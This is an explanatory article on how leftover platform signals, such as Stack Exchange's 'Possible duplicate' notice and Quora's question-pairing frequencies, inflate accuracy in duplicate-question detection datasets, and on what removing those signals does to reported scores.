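# Leftover Platform Signals in Duplicate-Question Datasets: How They Inflate Scores and What Removing Them Does

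## How duplicate-question datasets are made and where the leftover signals come from

Duplicate question detection is the task of deciding whether one answer would serve two questions, or of finding the earlier question that a new one repeats. It matters mostly to question-and-answer sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange, a network of community sites whose largest is the programming site Stack Overflow. Users of these sites keep asking questions that others have already answered. Stack Exchange users mark these duplicates by hand, and researchers use the marks to build datasets of labelled question pairs for training programs to detect duplicates.

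Some of those pairs also contain leftover cues, which are traces of the platform or of how the dataset was made that let a model predict the label without using the meaning of the questions. The most obvious is the duplicate notice, a line that Stack Exchange's software used to add to a question after users had closed it. The notice contained the words "Possible duplicate" and the title of the other question. A model trained on text that includes this line can score very well while learning almost nothing about questions.

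### One pair, two tasks

Bogdanova, dos Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Semantically Equivalent Questions in Online User Forums*, count two questions as equivalent if the exact same answer would do for both, a definition they took from Stack Exchange's policy on duplicates. Their example comes from Ask Ubuntu, the Stack Exchange site for users of the Ubuntu operating system. One user, under the title "I can't download anything and I can't watch videos", reports that a Skype download ended in an error about a zip file. Another user had asked, long before, "How can I install Windows software or games?" The two titles share almost no words, and the first user doesn't seem to know that the problem involves Windows. But the file was a Windows program, so the same answer works for both questions. Ubuntu cannot run such files directly, but a compatibility layer such as Wine can. The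 older question is the master question, and the newer one is its duplicate.

The example also shows why the task differs from spotting paraphrases, since the two questions lead to the same answer but don't mean the same thing.

The task can be classification, in which a program decides whether two questions are duplicates, or ranking, in which it orders earlier questions by how likely each is to be the master of a new one. *CQADupStack* (Hoogeveen, Verspoor and Baldwin, 2015) supplies data for both and compares each question only with earlier ones, because a working site would have no others. Ranking is closer to what a site needs when somebody has just typed a question. Classification also requires the dataset builder to supply pairs that are not duplicates, and much of the leftover signal comes from this step.

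### What happens to a flagged question

When a user posts a question on a Stack Exchange site, the record holds a title, a body, a few tags that name the subject, a date and the user's identifier. A program that judged the question on arrival would have only this information. Views, votes, comments and answers are added later.

The first user to flag a repeated question or vote to close it names the supposed master, and the software posts a comment under the question pointing to that master. As more voters pick the same master, the software upvotes the comment. The first written trace of the label therefore appears before any decision on whether the question is a duplicate.

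Closing a question used to take five votes from users with at least 3,000 points of reputation, which members earn on the site. Voters could choose different reasons for closing, and the site displayed the one with the most votes. Bogdanova and colleagues still describe five votes as the usual number for the Ask Ubuntu data of 2014. Under later rules, a moderator or a user with a gold badge in one of the question's tags can close a duplicate alone, and the person who asked the question can close it immediately by accepting a proposed duplicate. A closed question normally stays online but takes no new answers.

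When users close one post as a duplicate of another, the site also records a link between the two, as Martijn Pieters explained in *What is the purpose of PostLinks.xml in data dumps* (2014). The dataset labels come from these links. The public copy of the data lists them in a file of links between posts, where type 3 marks a duplicate and type 1 means that one post only mentions another.

The notice has a more complicated history, and that history determines which datasets contain it. At first, users who spotted a duplicate typed the link into the post themselves. On 20 May 2009, Stack Overflow's *Linking Duplicate Questions* (2009) announced that whenever votes closed a question as an "exact duplicate", the software would automatically revise the post to list the other questions at the top. From that day, the notice was part of the question's text.

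This ended in 2013, when the company overhauled the closing system. The site now generates the notice as a separate box each time it displays the page, and removes the box if users reopen the question. But the old notices stayed in the questions. The staff member animuson explained on Meta Stack Exchange (the site where users discuss the network itself) that the company had not updated those questions, and that anyone could edit or remove the notices. A commenter in a later thread there, *Add the duplicate link to the closed banner for old duplicates* (2020), dates the overhaul to February 2013. The commenter also says that the database had not stored duplicate links until then, and that the company filled them in afterwards by reading the automatic edits. If that is right, the label and the notice contain the same information for questions closed between May 2009 and February 2013.

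In a copy of the data from 2014, therefore, only duplicates closed before the overhaul have the notice in the body, unless somebody edited it out. Stack Overflow's *New post notices* (2019) announced a redesign of the banners across the network. These banners are outside the post's text, so they should not appear in a dataset built from the database, but a crawler that saves whole web pages would still pick them up.

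### From the dump to a labelled pair

The public copy is the Stack Exchange data dump, which the company has published since 2009. According to Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014), the dump came out quarterly and had just begun to include the links file. A researcher who wants duplicate pairs reads the links of type 3, looks up both questions in the posts file and joins each title to its body. The posts file contains the text as of the dump date, so the text of an old duplicate includes the duplicate notice as well as the author's words.

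The original wording is still in the dump, in a file of post history. *Reconstructing and Analyzing the Evolution of Stack Overflow Posts* describes this file as having one row for each version of a post, so one could go back to the version from before the question was closed. This takes more work, because the file also records changes to tags and titles. A derived dataset may also leave the history out. Hoogeveen and colleagues removed it from theirs as irrelevant to question-answering research.

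The links identify only duplicate pairs, so the dataset builder has to produce the non-duplicates. Some deliberate choice is unavoidable because duplicates are so rare among all possible pairs. *Ways of Asking and Replying in Duplicate Question Detection* (Rodrigues, Saedi and colleagues, 2017) used a September 2014 Ask Ubuntu dump with 167,765 questions, of which 17,115, or about one in ten, had a duplicate label. Those 167,765 questions form about 14 billion pairs, and if each duplicate has one master question, only about one pair in 800,000 is a duplicate. A random sample of 30,000 pairs would most likely contain no duplicates.

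Builders work around this by taking many or all of the linked pairs and adding a similar number of others. Bogdanova and colleagues found 15,277 linked pairs in the Ask Ubuntu dump of May 2014 and made sets of 24,000 pairs for training, 6,000 for testing and 1,000 for validation, each half duplicates. They must have used nearly every duplicate pair on the site but only a tiny fraction of the other pairs. Copy-and-paste repeats usually disappear from the site soon after somebody spots them, so the remaining duplicates tend to be questions that users worded differently.

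The simplest way to get the other half, the non-duplicates, is to draw two questions at random, as Bogdanova and colleagues did. Such pairs take little effort to make, and the label is almost always right, but many are very easy to tell apart from duplicates. One non-duplicate pair that Rodrigues and colleagues print from their Ask Ubuntu set puts "hiphop, nginx, spdy" next to a question about printing a spreadsheet from the command line. A program can reject that pair by noticing that the subjects differ. Counting shared words helps less than one might expect, though. Hoogeveen and colleagues measured the share of words that two questions have in common, leaving out the most frequent words, and found it low for both duplicates and random pairs, and only slightly higher for duplicates.

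Hard negatives are non-duplicate pairs chosen because the two questions look alike. For example, Quora's dataset pairs a question about whether a toothbrush should be wet or dry before the toothpaste goes on with one about which toothpaste is cheapest, though Quora used its own sampling methods to collect its pairs. Stack Exchange's "related" questions are a ready source of hard negatives. Its software finds them by comparing tags, titles and bodies after discarding the 10,000 most common English words, and CQADupStack records them separately from the duplicates. Using them as negatives has two drawbacks. First, a question very similar to another may well be a duplicate that nobody has flagged, so the labels get less reliable as the pairs get harder. Second, the rule that picks the pairs can make the labels easier to predict. If every negative comes from a program that looks for shared tags,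 a model can use shared tags as a clue to the label.

### Four kinds of leftover cue

A working system could use a signal that has little to do with meaning, provided the signal existed when the user posted the question and would still predict the label outside the dataset. A signal that fails either condition can raise a test score without making the program better at identifying duplicates. A model that relies on such a signal has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the dataset but does not perform the intended task.

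**Text written after the label.** The duplicate notice is the standard example. It fails the first test because it exists only because somebody has already assigned the label, which makes it a case of label leakage. Rodrigues and colleagues found that the notice accounted for about twenty percentage points of one model's accuracy on Ask Ubuntu data. Comments can leak the label too, since the automatic comment identifies the master question. Edits can also leak it, because askers who disagree with a closure often edit their question to explain how it differs from the other one, as Stack Exchange encourages them to do.

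**Record fields.** CQADupStack stores each question's tags, date and time, view count, votes, answers and the identifier of the user who asked. Askers pick tags when they post, and two questions about the same problem will probably share some in next year's data as well. A low answer count, however, can be a consequence of the duplicate label, because closing a question stops new answers. The older question's answers can also reveal the label. In *Changes to "close as duplicate"*, Shog9 announced that Stack Exchange voters could close a question as a duplicate only of one with an accepted or upvoted answer. The exceptions were questions by the same author, posts on meta sites and cases where a moderator overrides the rule. In data from after that change, a program could reject nearly every pair whose older question has no such answer, without reading the text. This would also work on the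 live site, but not on a forum without that rule.

The way a dataset pairs questions can itself signal which pairs are duplicates. The webmasters site in CQADupStack has 17,911 threads, and its users asked how to find suitable web hosting 106 times in one form or another. Suppose somebody built a balanced set from this site, using random pairs as negatives. The site's figures imply roughly 1,700 duplicate pairs. If voters had linked most of the web-hosting questions to one master question, that question would appear in about a hundred duplicate pairs. In the same number of random pairs, any given question would appear 0.2 times on average, so the master question would most likely not appear at all. A model could then learn to label any pair containing it a duplicate, and be right nearly every time. Part of this signal is real, since popular questions do attract repeats. But the near-certainty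 is selection bias, because it comes from how the builder drew the pairs and is absent from the questions as users ask them.

Data can also contain marks of its source, as a recent Stack Exchange dump did. In July 2024, the company skipped its regular upload to the Internet Archive and prepared to distribute the dump itself, as heise online reported in *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. A year later, users in the thread *Fabricated data in Posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps* (2025) found that each site's file they checked ended with an invented question and an invented answer, with identifiers above one billion. The cooking site's question was about making cheese from spoiled milk. Staff confirmed that the posts were a watermark. The volunteers behind Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), an unofficial re-upload, trace the practice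 to the dump of 30 June 2025 and had found no such records in the December dump when they posted it.

An invented question has no duplicate link, so it can enter a dataset only in a non-duplicate pair, where its enormous identifier reveals the label. One such record per site is too few to affect a score. But the same mechanism could seriously inflate scores where whole blocks of pairs differ in origin. For example, if a builder took the duplicates from raw dump text and the non-duplicates from a cleaned copy, a model could predict the labels from the formatting alone.

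### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of pairs that a program labels correctly. It means little unless it is compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. In a balanced set of 100 pairs, that baseline is 50%. If only 10 of the 100 pairs are duplicates, a program that labels every pair "not duplicate" reaches 90% accuracy without finding any duplicates. This is one good reason to balance a test set.

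A leftover cue likewise raises the score a program can get without comparing questions. Suppose a balanced set has 50 duplicates and 50 non-duplicates, and the notice appears in 30 of the duplicates and none of the non-duplicates. A program that labels a pair a duplicate only when it finds the notice gets 30 duplicates and all 50 non-duplicates right, for a score of 80%. To measure cues outside the text, researchers can use a content-blind baseline, which is a classifier that is not given the text of the questions. If it labels 65 of 100 balanced pairs correctly, the cues alone add 15 percentage points over guessing.

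A high score on balanced pairs also doesn't mean a classifier will work well when few pairs are duplicates. If a classifier is right on 90% of duplicates and 90% of non-duplicates, and it compares a new question with 1,000 earlier ones, one of which is the master, it will probably find the master but will also wrongly flag about 100 others as duplicates.

The usual measure for ranking in this field is recall-rate@k, the share of duplicate questions whose master appears among the first k results. If a program handles ten duplicates and puts the master in the top five for six of them, its recall-rate@5 is 60%. If two more masters rank between sixth and tenth, its recall-rate@10 is 80%. Shuffling 1,000 earlier questions at random would give a recall-rate@10 of 1%. When a program ranks every earlier question on a site, nobody has to choose the negatives, which removes that source of bias. The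 notice does at least as much harm here as in classification, because it contains the master's title and an ordinary keyword search would tend to put the master at or near the top of the list.

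## Removing the duplicate notice from Ask Ubuntu data

The best evidence on the duplicate notice comes from two papers about Ask Ubuntu. In 2015, Bogdanova and colleagues reported a neural network that told duplicates from non-duplicates with 92.9% accuracy. Two years later, Rodrigues and colleagues built the same kind of network and got 73.40% accuracy when they trained it on text without the notice, and 94.20% when they put the notice back.

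### The 2015 result

Bogdanova and colleagues trained their systems on 24,000 Ask Ubuntu pairs and tested them on 6,000, with random pairs as the non-duplicate half. They joined each question's title to its body and replaced every link with the same placeholder string. About 30% of posts contained text that users had formatted as code, which can include commands, file paths or long error messages. The network and the strongest baseline both performed best with this text deleted, so the main experiments leave it out. They describe no step that would have deleted the duplicate notice.

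The simplest baseline measured word overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of distinct words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It labeled a pair a duplicate if the result was above a threshold. The second baseline was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that learns to separate two classes from a list of features. The features recorded which sequences of one to four words each question contained. The third baseline added the overlap scores to the SVM's features.

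In a first round with 4,000 training pairs, word overlap reached 72.65% accuracy on the validation set, the SVM on word sequences 66.53%, the two combined 77.4%, and the network 92.4%. With all 24,000 training pairs, the combined baseline reached 82.4% on the test set (1,056 errors) and the network 92.9% (426 errors).

The network also seemed to need very little data. Going from 4,000 to 24,000 pairs improved it by only about one percentage point, while the SVM gained about nine. The paper credited the word representations, which were prepared from a large body of Ask Ubuntu text. With representations made from Wikipedia instead, validation accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.5%. In a repeat of the experiment on Meta Stack Exchange, which earlier researchers had described as one of the hardest sites for this task, the network still scored 92.68%.

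Their error analysis presents the network as better than the SVM at capturing meaning. One example pairs a question about installing Ubuntu without removing Windows with "How do I upgrade from x86 to x64 without losing settings?" The SVM wrongly classified these as duplicates, and the network didn't. But a network that mostly relied on the notice would also have classified this pair correctly, as long as neither question contained the notice.

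### How the network scores a pair

The network is a convolutional neural network, a type that applies the same small calculation at every position in a text. It works as follows:

1. It turns each word into a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding. The group computed these lists beforehand from about 121 million words of Ask Ubuntu posts, so words that occur in similar contexts start with similar numbers.
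2. It moves a three-word window along the text. At each position it joins the three embeddings into one list *z* of 600 numbers and computes tanh(*Wz* + *b*), which gives 300 new numbers. Training sets the weights *W* and *b*, and the function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1.
3. It adds up the results from all the windows and applies tanh again. Any question, however long, ends up as a list *r* of 300 numbers.
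4. It does the same for the other question, with the same weights.
5. It computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, *s* = (*r*₁ · *r*₂) / (|*r*₁| |*r*₂|). This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.
6. It labels the pair a duplicate if *s* is above a threshold, which the group chose on held-out pairs.

Each training pair has a label *y*, which is 1 for duplicates and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts the weights to make ½(*y* − *s*)² small across all pairs.

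This procedure treats the author's words and words added by the site's software the same way. If the newer question contains a notice with the master's title, the title's three-word windows occur in both texts. An eight-word title, the average length on Ask Ubuntu, contains six such windows. Each adds the same 300 numbers to both sums, which makes the two lists more alike. Training can also give these windows more weight.

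The words "Possible duplicate" are harder for this network to use on their own. It summarises each question as a list of numbers before comparing the two, so the phrase can't directly trigger a "yes". The network would have to give questions containing the phrase a list fairly similar to every other question's, while keeping the lists for ordinary questions different from one another. That is possible, but the copied title raises the similarity much more directly.

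### Taking the notice out and putting it back

Rodrigues and colleagues wanted to know how different methods handle long and short questions, and narrow and general subjects. They included the 2015 network because its reported score was among the best in the field. They took 30,000 pairs from the September 2014 dump and kept the 2015 paper's split and balance. They also used the settings given in that paper, and their software's defaults for the rest.

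The important difference in their preparation of the text was that they stripped out the markup for references, links and code snippets, which also removed the duplicate notice. The network then scored 73.40%, almost 20 points below the published figure.

The group suspected the notice, so they changed the cleaning step to keep the phrase "Possible duplicate" and the title after it, then retrained the network. It scored 94.20%, and its errors on 6,000 test pairs fell from 1,596 to 348.

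This is strong evidence about the notice, because both runs used the same network and the same pairs, and by the group's account only the phrase changed. The group reports one score for each condition and no repeated runs, but the 20.8-point difference is far larger than the sampling error on 6,000 pairs, which is about one percentage point either way.

The result doesn't mean that every duplicate became easier to recognise. A network with access to the notice may have stopped learning to compare the rest of the text, since doing so would have helped little. Training on text with the notice and testing on text without it could check this, but Rodrigues and colleagues don't report that combination.

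### Six systems on cleaned text

The cleaned data also changed the ranking of methods. Rodrigues and colleagues tested six systems, first on titles with bodies and then on titles alone:

| System | How it decides | Title and body | Title only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Share of words and short word sequences in common | 72.91% | 72.35% |
| Basic SVM | Word sequences plus overlap scores | 70.25% | 68.88% |
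| Advanced SVM | The same, plus shared nouns, negative words and a measure of similar meaning | 75.87% | 70.87% |
| Convolutional network | The 2015 design | 74.50% | 74.12% |
| Deep network | Several fully connected layers, after a system that won a 2016 competition task | 78.65% | 78.40% |
| Hybrid network | A convolutional layer followed by fully connected layers | 79.00% | 79.67% |

The 74.50% in the table comes from a variant that started from random embeddings. The version with prepared embeddings, which is closer to the 2015 design, scored 73.40%. It led word overlap by 0.49 points, or about 29 of the 6,000 test pairs, which is too small a difference to mean much. In the 2015 validation results, the network had led by almost 20 points.

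Other networks still had a lead. The hybrid beat word overlap by about six points on titles and bodies, and by seven on titles alone. *Semantic Equivalence Detection*, by Rodrigues, Saedi and colleagues, later reported a similar gap on 7,800 title pairs from CQADupStack, which covers twelve Stack Exchange sites. Word overlap scored 74.16% there, an SVM 71.23% and the hybrid network 81.51%. Neural networks therefore seem to help on this task, but far less than the 2015 comparison suggested.

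Titles never contained the notice, and the network scored 74.12% on titles alone, about the same as the 73.40% it scored on titles and cleaned bodies together. This suggests that its drop to 73.40% was not caused by stripping the markup and damaging the bodies. Undamaged bodies might still have helped, although the 2015 group had found that deleting code slightly improved their network.

### How much the notice gives away

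The following calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows what a program could score from the notice alone. In the September 2014 dump, the share of questions with a duplicate label was *d* = 17,115 / 167,765 = 0.102. Let *p* be the share of these labeled questions whose text contains the notice. The program calls a pair a duplicate if either question contains a notice.

On the duplicate half of a balanced test set, the rule is right whenever the newer question has its notice, which happens in a share *p* of the pairs. (A few master questions may carry notices of their own, which the calculation ignores.) On the other half, the rule is right only if neither question has a notice. A question drawn at random has one with probability *dp*, so two such questions are both free of notices with probability (1 − *dp*)². The accuracy is the average of the two halves:

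accuracy ≈ (*p* + (1 − *dp*)²) / 2

If every duplicate has the notice, *p* is 1 and the rule scores 90%. If half of them do, it scores 70%. At *p* = 1 the rule never misses a duplicate, and all its mistakes are random pairs in which one question is a duplicate of some third question. This is true of almost one random pair in five.

A model can avoid these mistakes by using the title inside the notice. Suppose a random pair puts a question about a broken wireless card next to one about printing, and the wireless question carries a notice naming an older wireless question. The bare rule labels the pair "duplicate" because a notice is present. A model that compares the title in the notice with the printing question finds no match and correctly labels the pair "not duplicate". If it did this perfectly, and answered "not duplicate" whenever there was no notice, its accuracy would be (1 + *p*)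 / 2, which is 100% at *p* = 1 and 75% at *p* = 0.5.

This matters because both published scores, 92.9% and 94.20%, are above the bare rule's maximum of 90%. A model could exceed 90% by using the title, or by combining the phrase with ordinary comparison of the texts. Another possible explanation is that the researchers drew their non-duplicates only from questions that nobody had flagged. No random pair would then contain a notice, and the bare rule would score (1 + *p*) / 2 in this case too. Rodrigues and colleagues describe the non-duplicates only as titles and bodies "that are not near duplicate", which doesn't show whether they excluded flagged questions.

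The formula (1 + *p*) / 2 gives a score of 94.20% only if about 88% of the duplicates contain the notice. The required share would be only slightly lower if the network also compared the remaining questions about as well as it did on cleaned text. But duplicates closed after early 2013, when the site stopped writing the notice into questions, shouldn't have it in their text. Unless these later duplicates made up a small part of the total, 94.20% looks too high.

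One possible explanation is that the Lisbon group found its duplicates by searching for the notice rather than using the separate file of links, so that every duplicate pair contained one. The group doesn't describe how it found them, and neither paper reports how many questions had the notice. The result of the removal experiment holds for the Lisbon data either way, but the size of the effect may differ in a dataset where fewer duplicates have the notice.

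### Did the notice cause the 2015 score?

The Lisbon experiment shows that the notice is enough to raise this type of network's score from the low seventies to the level that Bogdanova and colleagues reported. The claim that the notice produced the 2015 score is an inference, because Rodrigues and colleagues asked for the original dataset, got no reply, and never examined the text used to train the first network.

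Nobody can rebuild that dataset exactly from the description, either. The three sets total 31,000 pairs, half of them duplicates. That would take 15,500 duplicate pairs, but the May 2014 dump had only 15,277. The published sizes are probably rounded, but the two groups still worked from similar data rather than the same pairs.

Three methods appear in both papers in roughly comparable form:

| Method | 2015 data | 2017, notice removed | 2017, notice restored |
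|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 72.65% (validation) | 72.91% | not reported |
| SVM with word sequences and overlap | 82.4% | 70.25% | not reported |
| Convolutional network | 92.9% | 73.40% | 94.20% |

The bottom row is the main evidence for the inference. The SVM adds some support, because it also scored about 12 points better on the 2015 data. A notice in the text would explain both gaps. However, part of the SVM gap may exist because the 2015 group gave their SVM an additional feature for how often each word sequence occurred and tuned the model with a systematic search over settings.

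The word-overlap results, however, suggest that the 2015 text did not contain the master's title inside the notice. If it had, duplicates should have shared noticeably more words. Suppose two questions have 60 distinct words each, 10 of them in common. Their overlap is 10 out of 110, or 9%. If a notice adds "possible", "duplicate" and five words from the master's title that the newer question lacked, the overlap rises to 15 out of 112, or 13%. The overlap in random pairs would mostly stay the same, so the method should have separated the two groups better on the 2015 data than on the cleaned data. It scored practically the same on both.

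The way links were handled might explain this. The notice shows the other question's title as link text. If Bogdanova and colleagues replaced the whole link with their placeholder, they removed the title but kept the words "Possible duplicate". Word overlap would then have gained nothing from the notice, which matches the observed result.

But in that case the SVM on word sequences should have learned to use the phrase, since two-word sequences were among its features. It reached only 66.53%. By the formula above, the bare rule beats that score once about 42% of duplicates have the notice. The SVM had only 4,000 training pairs in this experiment, but 2,000 of them were duplicates, so even at 42% the phrase would have appeared in more than 800 of them. Perhaps the phrase got lost among thousands of other features, because this kind of SVM compares whole feature lists at once, but that explanation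 is less convincing given that the group searched for the best settings.

However the links were handled, one of the two simple baselines did worse than expected if most duplicates carried a notice.

The embeddings give another reason to doubt that the 2015 network depended only on the phrase "possible duplicate". The network lost about seven points when the group took its embeddings from Wikipedia. Wikipedia covers both words well, so a network that depended only on the phrase shouldn't have lost so much. A network that matched copied titles might have, because those titles are full of Ubuntu terms. The Lisbon group prepared its embeddings from 38 million words, compared with 121 million in 2015, and its network did slightly better without them. Its score of 73.40% may therefore understate what the original network would have scored on clean text, but even seven more points would close only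 about a third of the gap.

A high score on this forum doesn't prove that the notice was present, either. In *Attention-based model for predicting question relatedness on Stack Overflow* (2021), Pei, Wu and colleagues tested a newer network on the cleaned Ask Ubuntu data the Lisbon group had released. Their network aligns the words of the two questions before it decides, and it reached 96.25%. They also quote scores from *Question Relatedness on Stack Overflow* (2019) of 87% for a network that reads the text in both directions and 90% for an SVM with a similarity measure that counts related words as well as identical ones.

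These scores are surprisingly far above the 79% of the best Lisbon system. Better methods may well be the reason, because a good measure of subject similarity should reject most random non-duplicates. The released data could also contain some other cue that the older systems missed. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that accuracy above 90% is possible without the notice. However, the 2015 network itself reached at most 74.50% on the cleaned data, so the later scores do little to support its original result.

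The notice is still the most likely explanation for most of the 92.9%. No other known difference between the two experiments would account for close to 20 points, and restoring the notice brought the Lisbon network to within 1.3 points of the published score. However, the two baselines are a good reason to leave the question open. Counting how often the phrase appears in the prepared 2015 text, or in the May 2014 dump if that text is unavailable, would help a great deal.

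### What happened to the 92.9%

Bogdanova and colleagues don't appear to have published a response. The Lisbon group returned to the subject in 2018 at a workshop on replicating research in language technology. The programme, reproduced in Tomedes' *4REAL Workshop 2018*, lists their paper as "A 20% Jump in Duplicate Question Detection Accuracy?", with a subtitle about replicating the IBM team's experiment and "finding problems in its data preparation". That wording is firmer than the 2017 paper, which offered the notice as a hypothesis to explain the gap and barely criticised the original data preparation.

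Some later researchers adopted the correction. Pei and colleagues cite the 2018 paper, explain that the Lisbon group removed explicit clues to avoid a biased result, and use what they call the "no-clue" version. Others kept quoting the old figure. Kale, Rayasam and colleagues (2022), in *Mining Duplicate Questions of Stack Overflow*, describe the 2015 network as a baseline with 92.9% accuracy and don't mention the notice. They criticise it for handling long-range patterns and program code poorly, and propose more elaborate networks to fix that. A reader who accepted that baseline would conclude that the best Lisbon system, at 79% on titles and bodies, was almost 14 points worse.

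## Predicting Quora labels without reading the questions

Deleting the duplicate notice worked on the Ask Ubuntu data because the notice was part of the text. Quora's dataset has a leftover cue that text cleaning can't remove, because it is in the list of question pairs. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier without the text of the questions, and it labeled 79.63% of a balanced test set correctly. A neural network that used the text scored 82.58%.

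### What Quora released

In January 2017, Quora published over 400,000 question pairs from its site. The company wants a single page for each distinct question, however people word it, and it hoped outside researchers would find better ways to spot duplicates. Each line of the file holds two questions, an identifier for each, and a label that marks the pair as duplicate or not. The file has no tags, dates, answers or duplicate notices.

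Quora said its original sampling method returned many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so it added non-duplicates. One source was pairs of "related questions", which share a subject but ask different things. Quora didn't name the other sources or say how many pairs came from each. It also warned that the questions don't represent what people ask on the site, partly because of this mix of sources and partly because it removed some questions, such as those with extremely long details.

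Related questions are hard negatives, and they probably made the task harder for programs that compare wording. But they may also have made the labels much easier to guess for anyone who looked at which questions are paired in the file.

### What competitors found on Kaggle

Competitors on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, were the first to exploit this. More than 3,300 teams entered its 2017 contest on the Quora data. They trained on 404,290 pairs, of which 149,263 (36.9%) were duplicates, and had to predict labels for another 2,345,796. Software had generated most of the test pairs to deter cheating, and Kaggle left those out of the scoring.

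Teams gave each pair a probability of being a duplicate. Kaggle scored these predictions by log loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability a team gave to the correct label. Lower scores are better. A pair scores 0.105 if the team gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.693 if it gave 0.5.

The sampling first showed up in the share of duplicates. Lo and Lin's *Kaggle Quora Question Pairs* describes how a competitor could estimate this share for the test set by submitting the same probability for every pair. Lo and Lin submitted 0.369 and got a log loss of 0.554. Each duplicate has a loss of −ln(0.369) = 0.997 and each non-duplicate has a loss of −ln(0.631) = 0.460, so an average of 0.554 means that only about 17% of the scored pairs were duplicates. They then reweighted their training data to match.

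More surprisingly, the pairings themselves predicted the labels. InData Labs' *How to Win Kaggle Competition Based on an NLP Task* (2017), by a team that won a silver medal, explains this by drawing the dataset as a network, with a point for each question and a line for each pair. The number of lines that meet at a question and the number of neighbors two questions share were both very strong predictors. Another competitor's *Question Occurrence Frequencies* explains the first: the more often a question appears in the contest data, the more likely a pair containing it is to be a duplicate.

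Neither feature uses labels, so competitors could include the test pairs when computing them. One competitor who finished in the top 12% wrote in *Identifying duplicate questions on Quora* (Towards Data Science) that the roughly two million test pairs added a lot to the network, and that question frequency alone gave "a huge gain". Competitors called these "magic features" and argued over whether those who had found them should publish them to make the competition fairer.

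The size of the gains is less clear from these accounts. Lo and Lin report that their neural networks reached a log loss of about 0.30 to 0.32 and an accuracy of about 85% from the text alone, and that the magic features then helped a lot, but they don't give a score for the magic features alone. Pang, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Kaggle*, report a final log loss of 0.11768 on the part of the test set that decided the ranking, which put them fourth. For comparison, predicting a 17.4% chance of a duplicate for every pair would score about 0.46. The fourth-place system combined many models and text features with the network features, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the pairings.

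Their last step did use the pairings directly. They sorted the test pairs by clique size and rescaled the predicted probabilities separately for each size. A clique is a group of questions in which every two appear as a pair in the file. InData Labs likewise gave their neural network a third input, next to the two questions, for the magic features.

Competitors also found a cue in the question identifiers. According to Lo and Lin, somebody looked up questions on Quora and worked out that the identifiers followed the order of posting. The share of duplicates fell as the identifiers rose, perhaps because Quora was getting better at preventing repeats. The test set had no identifiers, so some competitors rebuilt them by copying the identifier of any question that also occurred in the training data and numbering the rest in order of appearance.

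InData Labs doubted that any of this would help Quora. They wrote that the contest solutions won't work in real life if the dataset's structure isn't typical of the whole site.

### The three features

Zhang and colleagues turned the competitors' discovery into a controlled test with three features:

- how often the first question of the pair occurs in the dataset
- how often the second question occurs
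- how many other questions the dataset pairs with both of them

The third feature counts the partners that two questions share, where a question's partners are the questions it is paired with in the dataset.

The paper illustrates the setup with a list of six pairs: 1-2, 1-3, 1-5, 2-3, 2-4 and 2-6. The numbers stand for questions, and the classifier gets nothing else. To compute the features for the pair 1-2:

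1. Question 1 occurs in 1-2, 1-3 and 1-5, so its count is 3.
2. Question 2 occurs in 1-2, 2-3, 2-4 and 2-6, so its count is 4.
3. Question 1's partners are 2, 3 and 5, and question 2's partners are 1, 3, 4 and 6. Only question 3 is on both lists, so the shared-partner count is 1.

For the pair 2-6, the values are 4, 1 and 0. Question 6 occurs only once, paired with question 2, so the two can't have a partner in common.

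These values come from the whole list, including the test pairs, but not from any labels. A classifier can learn from the training pairs that a certain combination of counts usually means "duplicate" and apply this to the test pairs. Zhang and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts pairs using a series of simple checks, such as whether the shared-partner count is above some number.

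### The scores on Quora

The test set had about 10,000 pairs, half of them duplicates, so guessing would score 50%. The three features alone scored 79.63%. The text-reading network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. It scored 82.58%, a figure the paper took from earlier work. The three features gave about nine-tenths of the LSTM's improvement over guessing.

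For comparison, the group also trained a random forest on 15 simple text features, such as word overlap and difference in length. It scored 68.20%, considerably lower than the score from counting how often questions occur in the file.

The paper also reports scores for each feature alone and for some combinations:

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count of the first question | 65.90% |
| Count of the second question | 69.84% |
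| Both counts | 74.75% |
| Shared partners | 79.66% |
| All three | 79.63% |

The two counts predict the label better together than separately because a pair is usually a duplicate when both questions occur often, but usually isn't when one occurs often and the other rarely.

But the shared-partner count alone does as well as all three features together. The difference between 79.66% and 79.63% is about three test pairs. More elaborate descriptions of the network also added little, and the best reached 80.47%.

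### The same test on other datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the features on five more datasets of sentence pairs. SNLI and MultiNLI have labels for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. MSRP contains sentence pairs labeled as paraphrases or not. SICK has one set of labels for inference and another for how closely the sentences are related. The group used a threshold to turn the relatedness labels into yes-or-no labels. The ByteDance data come from a Kaggle contest on fake news.

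In this table, "more network features" means the three counts plus a larger set that includes longer paths between two sentences and embeddings that summarize a sentence's position in the network.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Three counts | More network features | LSTM that reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 50.00% | 79.63% | 80.47% | 82.58% |
| ByteDance | 68.59% | 78.24% | 85.73% | 86.45% |
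| SICK, relatedness | 50.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 70.2% |
| SNLI | 33.7% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 77.6% |
| MSRP | 66.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
| SICK, inference | 56.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 71.3% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 35.6% | 32.1% | 32.7% | 66.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 36.5% | 31.1% | 33.8% | 66.9% |

The paper classifies four of the six datasets (Quora, ByteDance, SICK and SNLI) as significantly biased. That is fair as a claim that the pattern exists, but its size varies widely. On SNLI, the three counts add 2.9 points to the baseline and the LSTM is still about 40 points ahead, so anyone comparing text models there has little reason to worry about this cue. On Quora and ByteDance, the cue could account for most of a model's score.

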